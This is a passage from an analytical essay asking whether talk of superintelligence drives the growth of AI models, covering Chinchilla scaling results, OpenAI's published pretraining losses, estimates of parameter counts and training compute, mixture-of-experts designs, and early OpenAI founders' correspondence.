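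As predicted, Chinchilla outperformed Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Professional forecasters had expected the best model in June 2023 to reach 63.4%, and Chinchilla beat that more than a year early. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of harder tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also needed much less compute to run.

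The exact constants in the published fit are less certain than the overall result. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the original data and disputed both the fit and its confidence intervals. The interval for the exponent relating the best model size to compute ran only from 0.454 to 0.455, which looks oddly narrow for an estimate based on a few hundred training runs. Small differences between predictions therefore mean little. For example, the published constants imply that even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.937, but a slightly different fit could easily reverse that order. The correction doesn't affect the exam scores, which were measured on two models that DeepMind trained.

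Chinchilla is some of the better evidence on whether talk of superintelligence drives the growth of models. DeepMind's founders had wanted to build a superintelligence since 2010, and nothing suggests that they changed their minds between Gopher and Chinchilla. Yet the company made Chinchilla a quarter of Gopher's size after new measurements of the best model size for a given compute budget. Arthur Mensch, who now runs Mistral and does not believe in AGI, was one of the paper's lead authors. He and his colleagues could agree on the best size whatever each of them believed about AGI.

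The cost of serving customers has since pushed sizes down further. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that will answer billions of questions also pays for every parameter each time it uses the model, so it may prefer a smaller model trained for much longer. It would not make that choice if it wanted size for its own sake. According to Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, developers now train leading models on up to 100 times as much text as Chinchilla's ratio implies.

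However, a company can't decide how much to spend from scaling laws alone. Chinchilla's published formula predicts that ten times the compute, divided well between model size and training data, would lower the loss by about 0.07. Another tenfold increase would lower it by about 0.05. Each increase costs ten times as much as the one before and lowers the loss by less. To judge whether the next one is worth paying for, the company has to estimate what a lower loss is worth, which requires a forecast of its sales, of what its rivals will do, or of superintelligence. The experiments explain how companies divided their budgets much better than why the budgets grew.

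### From lower loss to superintelligence

Neither formula refers to intelligence. If a model's loss reached 1.69, it would predict Hoffmann's text as well as anything could, but we can't tell from the formula whether that would require superhuman reasoning. Even modest changes in loss are hard to translate into abilities. Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 3% lower than Gopher's, and it scored almost 8 percentage points higher on MMLU. But it did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and nobody could have predicted that from the loss.

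In 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs, and that general methods using more computation had repeatedly beaten those programs, for example in chess, Go and speech recognition. The lesson was bitter because it made much of the researchers' ingenuity look wasted. Sutton was generalising from decades of AI research, not from a scaling law, and he had in mind methods that search or learn, which do not always need a larger model. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion mainly by searching through more positions.

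Sutton's explanation was that computation keeps getting cheaper, so someone who accepts it could wait for the price to fall. But developers have also spent more and more money, as Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker point out in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024). The bitter lesson explains why a laboratory would eventually use large amounts of computation, but not why it would pay for them now. A company has a reason to pay now if it wants to be first, whether to build superintelligence or to win a market.

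The pseudonymous writer Gwern wrote the other essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. Gwern had expected the gains from size to fade before models reached about 100 billion parameters, but they continued with GPT-3, which had 117 times as many parameters as its predecessor. GPT-3 could also learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Gwern concluded that intelligence might come from simple learning methods applied at a large enough scale, and called this idea the scaling hypothesis.

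The argument for scaling is roughly that a model first learns the easy regularities in text, such as common phrases, and its remaining errors then come from harder material, such as sums or the steps of an argument. A small model, or one trained on little text, can get by with memorising. But the internet contains too many different sums to memorise, so at some point it becomes simpler for the model to learn how to add. By this reasoning, if enough of human thought leaves traces in text, a model that keeps reducing its errors must eventually learn to do much of what people do when they think.

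This is a good argument that loss and ability should improve together, and later models have largely confirmed it. But it doesn't show which abilities will emerge when. Gwern asked how anyone could predict that, and had no answer beyond extending the lines on the graphs by eye. The argument also doesn't establish that a model trained on human writing would go far beyond the best humans.

People who accept the scaling hypothesis see the same scaling curves as evidence that larger models will make better products and eventually lead to AGI. This makes it hard to tell whether developers train larger models because they sincerely believe in AGI or because they expect a better product. The two kinds of developer should differ mainly in how much they are willing to lose in pursuit of their goal.

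Gwern, writing about 2020, described GPT-3 as arriving to remarkably little interest from researchers, and thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy, let alone start an arms race. Both the measured scaling curves and the argument for AGI were public by then. Most of the money came after ChatGPT, which suggests that neither was enough to attract it without a product that ordinary people could try.

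### Tasks that do not need a large model

Varoquaux and colleagues dispute the idea that bigger is better, though they don't claim that scale is useless. In a paper revised in 2025, they compared performance with model size or training time for six kinds of task and found that performance often levels off early. For outlining organs in medical scans, a model that used about 1 gigabyte of memory did well. Detecting objects in photographs took about 0.7 gigabytes, which is some 350 million parameters at the usual two bytes each. Labelling every part of a scene took up to 3 gigabytes. For data in tables, the kind most businesses keep, methods based on decision trees predicted better than neural networks and trained much faster.

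Varoquaux and colleagues add examples from published applications. A study of epilepsy patients found no difference between deep learning and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, in predicting seizure outcomes. A robot that could serve dishes relied on a vision model from 2016 with 11 million parameters. They also found that performance varied as much among models of similar size as between models of different sizes.

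Most of these tasks are narrow and have a fixed goal. Once a model can find nearly all the objects in a photograph, adding parameters can't improve it much. General language understanding needed the most memory of the six, at more than 20 gigabytes, and it comes closest to what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. So the comparison is good evidence that a hospital or a bank can often use a small model, but much weaker evidence that companies selling general models were wrong to enlarge them. Varoquaux and colleagues also describe general intelligence as an "ill-defined, illusory, and unattainable goal". General intelligence is still loosely defined, but "unattainable" is hard to defend now that a language model can solve open problems in mathematics.

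Their argument that the preference for scale reinforces itself is more relevant to the causal claim. They argue that a few benchmarks define what counts as the best model, and scaling up is the most dependable way to win on them. Reviewers ask for experiments on large models before they accept a paper. Most universities can't afford these, so academics turn to companies for computing power, and the companies influence which questions get asked. Research on small models then earns less recognition, and the next generation of researchers learns to build large ones.

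This loop doesn't depend on talk of superintelligence, since researchers could enlarge their models to get published and promoted without thinking about AGI. It also describes academic research better than company budgets, because OpenAI doesn't need a conference reviewer's approval to train a model. But companies compete on the same benchmarks, so they face some of the same pressure.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker makes a similar criticism in her 2025 essay "On the Slow Death of Scaling". She argues that the belief in scaling brought companies a windfall of capital and marginalized universities, even though the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Her evidence includes small recent models that outperform much larger older ones. Like Chinchilla, these show that size is a poor guide to quality when training methods differ. But Hooker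 blames the belief that more computation makes better models, which an investor can hold without expecting superintelligence. Even if she is right about the windfall, it would not follow that talk of superintelligence produced it.

### What OpenAI's loss record shows

In November 2026 OpenAI released figures that let outsiders check some of the forecasts that scaling would stall. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. These losses can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94 because the text and tokenization differ. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-4 typically gave the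 correct token a probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

The loss fell much faster after February 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until that month and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, OpenAI would have needed almost seven years to get from GPT-4's loss to 0.76.

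Gwern's early prediction that the gains would fade near 100 billion parameters failed with GPT-3. In 2024 and 2025, many observers concluded that pretraining had reached a plateau, especially after GPT-4.5, a larger model, disappointed them. Raschka had argued against this at the time, and in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) he saw OpenAI's record as confirmation. The observers were right that the loss had barely moved, but the recent drop showed that they were wrong to expect this to last. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

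The cause of the acceleration is still disputed. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research using computing power it already had. That would produce a sudden drop without any new law of progress. It would also mean that the old scaling laws had not failed during the plateau, because OpenAI had not completed the larger runs that would have tested them.

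The plateau weakens the simplest version of the causal claim, that strong talk of superintelligence reliably produces much better base models. Altman wrote about superintelligence arriving in "a few thousand days" in September 2024, in the middle of the period when OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved. If gw is right, however, OpenAI was trying to train a much better base model and failing, which is still consistent with the claim that talk makes companies try.

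### How much came from methods

OpenAI's models became much more capable during the plateau. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests. The pretraining loss does not reflect this second stage. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made the point in a reply to Pachocki. He is the same Jared Kaplan who led the 2020 study, and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports these figures from his reply, with each model's score on a general index of capability:

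| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the score rose by 22 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, yet scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differed little in loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140. For a while, then, developers gained more from better training after pretraining than from a larger base model. This roughly matches Varoquaux and colleagues' claim that much more than scale had driven progress.

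Scores on broader measures also rose faster while OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on an index of many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. It notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more reinforcement learning.

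METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. Epoch AI notes that the growth of these horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the horizons, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than the exact horizon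 of any one model.

The capability indices show no break in early 2026 to match the sudden fall in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they benefit from producing more tokens before they answer. Loss doesn't capture this difference because it measures one prediction at a time. The hypothesis has had less review than METR's usual reports.

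In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimated how much methods contribute to progress by comparing reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). So about half of the progress came from something other than a lower pretraining loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' private models.

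Better data and better designs also lower the loss, so the other half did not all come from size. Patel and Han tested this by combining the published training methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved results as much as using 12 times the training compute, and better model designs and training methods improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 could match a 2019 result with about 1/44 of the compute.

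Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, less than a fifty-thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute, so the ratio may be very different at the scale of a leading model. Patel and Han think careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from almost anything. They also argue that better designs helped mainly by making very large runs possible, because they kept the runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. If so, better methods and greater scale are not really competing explanations, because the methods helped companies to scale.

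Sam McCandlish, the other leader of the 2020 study and now Anthropic's chief architect, said that people tend to overestimate how much compute a leading company uses, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train, many of them far less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated that a trillion parameters is the best size for a model trained with about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. If Anthropic trains on at least as much text per parameter as they recommended, most of these Claude models use fewer than a trillion parameters on each token. Their total parameter counts could be larger, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token.

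OpenAI's record plots loss against the date of each model, and Raschka would like to see the same points plotted against training compute. Even that plot would not isolate the effect of size, since the same compute can be used for more parameters or more text. For readers to isolate it, OpenAI would have to publish how many parameters its models have.

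## How model size and training compute have changed

Talk of superintelligence can drive the growth of AI models only if the models are growing. The parameter counts of the leading models rose enormously until about 2021 and again with GPT-4, fell over the next year and a half, and have probably been rising since. The compute used in the largest known training runs has grown more steadily.

OpenAI stopped publishing the parameter counts of its leading models with GPT-4 in March 2023, so many later figures are estimates. The largest public collection is Epoch AI's *AI Models*, a database of more than 3,500 models. Epoch AI takes figures from developers' publications where it can. Otherwise it estimates them from a model's design and training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. It labels a figure "confident" if it should be right within a factor of 3, "likely" within a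 factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30. If a speculative estimate is 1 trillion parameters, the true count could be anywhere from about 33 billion to 30 trillion.

In the table, "disclosed" figures come from the developer, "calculated" figures come from the rule of thumb (6 × parameters × tokens) using disclosed parameter and token counts, and "estimated" figures are outsiders' inferences.

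| Model | Released | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion, disclosed | 10²¹, estimated |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion, disclosed | 3 × 10²³, calculated |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion, disclosed | 5 × 10²³, calculated |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion, disclosed | 6 × 10²³, calculated |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion, estimated | 2 × 10²⁵, estimated |
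| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 200 billion, estimated | Unknown |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion, disclosed | 4 × 10²⁵, disclosed |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Perhaps 7 trillion, estimated | 1 to 6 × 10²⁶, estimated |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3 trillion, according to Musk | 5 × 10²⁶, estimated |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion, disclosed | 3 × 10²⁴, estimated |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Unknown | Less than GPT-4.5, estimated |
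| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion, disclosed | 10²⁵, calculated |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 9.7 trillion, estimated | Unknown |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion, disclosed | Unknown |

The early compute figures are fairly reliable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates 10²⁷ operations with a million repeats of GPT-2's training run, and tmychow's figure for GPT-3 in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* matches the one from the rule of thumb. GPT-4's numbers are much less reliable. Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) bases its estimate of GPT-4's compute on rumours that OpenAI used 20,000 to 25,000 Nvidia chips, and the figure of 1.8 trillion parameters is also a rumour.

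### Rapid growth, then a reversal

OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 in two years. According to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (2026), the consultancy Omdia calculated that leading models grew more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021, but only about 5% a year after that. Omdia's analyst Alexander Harrowell noted that earlier slowdowns like this came during "AI winters", when funding dried up, which did not happen this time.

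One cause was the Chinchilla result, which led developers to train smaller models on more text. Meta, for example, kept its Llama model at 70 billion parameters from the second generation to the third and used the additional compute to train it on more text.

After GPT-4, leading models shrank. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, calculated that the earlier trend would have produced models with close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024, but he estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion. He inferred this from prices and speeds, because a smaller model costs less to run and produces tokens faster. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also produced 100 to 150 tokens a second, while GPT-4 Turbo, an intermediate version, reached 55 at most.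 Erdil compared these figures with the estimated cost of running scaled-down versions of GPT-4 on newer chips, and the best match was about an eighth of GPT-4's size.

He warned that the estimate for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two. It also depends on OpenAI's profit margin, which he had to guess. But evidence from published models supports the same conclusion. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion, both beat the original GPT-4 on benchmarks. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60.0% on the exam-style test MMLU. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion could score higher, according to figures Scientific American reports from the AI Index, an annual survey of the field.

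Commercial success can also make models smaller, and this is Erdil's main explanation for the shrinkage. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, so many people wanted to use the models that the cost of answering them, which favours smaller models, became a large part of the total. Reasoning models raised that cost further because they write many tokens that the user never sees. Developers also used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. This leaves a gap in the record, because a company that distils may have trained a very large model and never released it.

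Altman had announced the change early. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* reports that in April 2023 he compared the race for more parameters to chipmakers' old race for higher clock speeds, which had reached a dead end. Hogarth published his essay on "God-like AI" the same month.

### GPT-4.5 and the move to reinforcement learning

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt to return to size. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision often used in training, and large runs might achieve 40% of that. The low estimates then give

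40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations,

and the high ones give about 5.7 × 10²⁶. No single cluster had enough chips available, so OpenAI spread the run over several.

GPT-4.5 was expensive to use. Lockwood reports in *GPT 4.5* that OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input as it did for GPT-4o, and 10 times as much for output. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from developers within months.

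OpenAI then made GPT-5 from a smaller base model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 was the first GPT model to take less training compute than its predecessor. Before September 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much on pretraining as on everything after it. New methods of reinforcement learning then made the later stage far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and time, and Anthropic was ahead in coding, so competition led OpenAI to train a smaller model.

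Using projections reported by The Information, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI still increased its spending on computing for research and development, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. That spending includes final training runs, but in 2024 most of it went to experiments.

### The biggest runs and the best models

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two rates (3.5 × 1.49) gives 5.2, close to the reported fivefold growth in compute. Most of that growth came from higher spending, and the rest came from cheaper computation.

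Epoch AI counts a model as "frontier" if its training compute was among the ten highest when it came out, so the fivefold yearly trend describes the largest training runs, not necessarily the best models. Most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while growth of five times a year would have multiplied it by 56 over the same period.

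There is also less evidence about the largest runs than there used to be. Training compute rose about 1,700-fold in just over five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or 4.3-fold a year, which is within Epoch AI's range of 4- to 6-fold for the trend. But in 2026, a summary of Epoch AI's findings still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run. Either the largest runs had stopped growing for a while or companies had stopped revealing enough for outsiders to estimate their compute.

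Nesov thinks training runs kept growing, and estimates that the largest models of 2026, perhaps including GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos 5, took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. He bases this on how much electrical power a company could devote to training, assuming a three-month run. However, Anthropic's chief architect has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations. Both could be right if Mythos 5 is an exception, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about inferring what a company trains from the data centres it has.

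### Mixture-of-experts models

"Size" has also become ambiguous. A dense model such as GPT-3 uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the computation depends on the active parameters, meaning those used for one token, but the whole model still has to fit in memory.

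DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. The Chinese company trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

A dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would have needed about 3.2 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations to train on the same text, 33 times as many as DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek's model has nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses less than a third as many on each token. It could therefore be cited as evidence that models have grown or shrunk since 2020, depending on which parameters are counted.

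The inactive parameters are still useful. DeepSeek also trained a smaller version with 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. It had less factual knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its size, but it reasoned about as well as the larger version when given more time. A company may therefore choose a large total parameter count to increase its model's knowledge, while keeping the active count small to reduce the cost of running it.

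Memory limits a model's total number of parameters. Nesov assumes that the model takes up half the memory in a group of linked chips, at two parameters per byte. Two servers with H100 chips together have 1,280 gigabytes, enough for about 1.3 trillion parameters. Two racks of the later GB200 chips have 28,000 gigabytes, enough for about 28 trillion. By his estimate, hardware limited model size in 2024 but no longer does. This would explain why sizes fell and then recovered, even if companies' beliefs about superintelligence did not change.

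### Open and secret sizes in 2025 and 2026

The best published evidence that models are growing again comes from China. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, according to AIwire's *China’s Moonshot AI Releases Trillion Parameter Model Kimi K2* (2025). A year later, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* listed 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, roughly triple both earlier counts. Alibaba followed with a preview of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). In November, People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) called Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro the largest open model in the world, without giving a parameter count.

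Moonshot's explanation was that "more parameters mean a higher ceiling for its capabilities", as quoted in Xinhua's *Chinese company releases world's largest open-source AI model* (2026). This claim about returns to scale doesn't require a forecast of superintelligence. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, attributes the growth of Chinese models to lower costs and investors' enthusiasm. That enthusiasm may come from what investors hear about AGI, so the critics' account could still be partly right.

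Large open models do not necessarily take much compute to train. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, another LessWrong post, estimates that Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 with 100 to 200 times less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5.

Estimates for the leading American models are much less certain. Alan D. Thompson, who publishes a table of model sizes, describes a method introduced by Bojie Li of Pine AI in April 2026. Li tested 89 open models on factual questions, fitted a curve relating their scores to their parameter counts, and used it to estimate the size of closed models. He estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. The method assumes that OpenAI's models store facts about as efficiently as the open ones do. If better training data lets OpenAI's models store more facts per parameter, the estimate is too high. Even the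 bottom of the interval is larger than GPT-4, so sizes have probably recovered from the dip of 2024. This fits poorly with Omdia's figure of 5% a year, unless Omdia was counting other models.

Musk is unusual in announcing his models' sizes. In November 2025 he told an investment conference that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, and would arrive early in 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. Asked later whether xAI would reach AGI with one of its coming models, he answered "Grok 5", according to the software vendor MindStudio. xAI's public model had only 500 billion parameters at the time. By July 2026 its Grok 4.5 had 1.5 trillion, and Musk said that a model with 2 trillion was finishing its first stage of training, according to Basenor's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026). If his figures are right, he was promising AGI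 from a giant model while xAI was serving customers models much smaller than Grok 4. Announced sizes are weaker evidence than the sizes of released models, because a parameter count can be part of the pitch to investors.

### Which quantity moves with the talk

The next table lists selected prominent moments of talk about superintelligence beside what happened to models and computing. It doesn't measure how much people talked.

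| Talk | Parameters of leading models | Training compute | Total computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023: Hogarth's "God-like AI" | Fell until late 2024 | Best models stayed below three times GPT-4's level | New chip capacity grew about sixfold a year in 2023 |
| September 2024 to January 2025: Altman's "a few thousand days", Son's "very, very soon" | Rose with GPT-4.5, fell with GPT-5 | Rose with GPT-4.5, fell with GPT-5 | OpenAI's capacity more than quadrupled in 2025 |
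| July to September 2026: Altman on the singularity, Huang on AGI | Rose in open Chinese models, unpublished elsewhere | Too early to tell | OpenAI had already committed to tripling its spending on computing |

Parameter count is the measure that least fits the claim that talk of superintelligence drives model growth, because leading models shrank during 2023 and 2024, when such talk was already prominent. GPT-4.5 came out five months after Altman's "few thousand days" remark, but a training run of 90 to 165 days had to begin by about November 2024, and OpenAI had to secure the chips before that. Lockwood suspects that the models' results influenced the talk instead, and writes that Altman stopped talking about imminent superintelligence after GPT-4.5 flopped. If Altman did stop, it wasn't for long, since he wrote in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that the takeoff had started.

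Total computing rose through all three periods, but this is weak evidence that talk of superintelligence drives growth, because almost everything else about AI rose too. Suppose mentions of superintelligence double each year and a company's computing capacity quadruples each year. On a logarithmic chart, both are straight lines, with a correlation of exactly 1. Any two quantities that grow at steady rates have this correlation, even if neither affects the other.

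Rising revenue fits the growth in computing power just as well as talk of superintelligence does. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 14-fold over the same two years, from $2.1 billion to $30 billion. It also describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, which pays for computing, which makes AI better. This loop could run without any talk of superintelligence.

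A fairer test is whether computing grows faster than usual after talk of superintelligence increases. New chip capacity grew fastest in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, even though Altman and Huang were making bolder claims by 2026. This counts somewhat against the critics, but chip factories can't expand at will, and the talk in 2023 coincided with ChatGPT's first full year. Any effect could also be delayed, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A speech in 2024 might not affect computing capacity until 2026. With so few years of data, an analyst who is free to choose the delay can make almost any account of the talk's influence fit.

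Talk of superintelligence could still be driving companies' spending on computing, and the evidence points to continued growth in that spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But total spending is too broad a measure to test the claim. OpenAI used about half its computing in 2025 to answer queries, which sales can explain. Capital expenditure across the industry is approaching $1 trillion a year, but most AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues.

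Talk of superintelligence is most likely to drive spending on computing for research and development, which includes experiments and large training runs that may never become products. Companies have to pay for this computing before they know whether anyone will buy the result. OpenAI spent $9 billion on it in 2025, and its annualised revenue that August was about $13 billion. A company that spends on that scale is counting on something much larger than its current sales, which could be superintelligence or just many more customers.

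## What company leaders said in private and in public

Leaders of AI companies often explain in public why they need more computing power, usually to people whose money, labour or approval they want. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows what some of them told one another, because it made public many private emails, text messages and diary entries. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed its mission as a non-profit.

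### OpenAI's founders, 2015 to 2019

The goal of building AGI before Google predates OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", and a month later he described its mission as creating the first general AI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles the released correspondence, including both messages. OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time, so neither revenue nor scaling laws can explain why its founders started it.

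Musk testified that the whole story began when Larry Page insulted him by calling him a "specieist", according to Fortune (2026). Altman testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

Google's spending also influenced the sum that OpenAI announced. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to say $1 billion, because the smaller figure would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever others didn't give. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) disclosed that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The announced sum was therefore about seven times what the founders' belief in AGI had raised.

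The founders wanted AGI from the start, but they did not always think it required enormous computers. In February 2016, Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that the field lacked key ideas, that top people produce them, and that massive computer clusters "play a less important role".

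OpenAI wanted much more computing power before it had large models. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Researchers had recently learned to run a single experiment on hundreds of chips, and he estimated that a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete. His example was OpenAI's work on training a program to play the video game Dota 2. Each experiment used more than a thousand processor cores, although the neural networks were extremely small.

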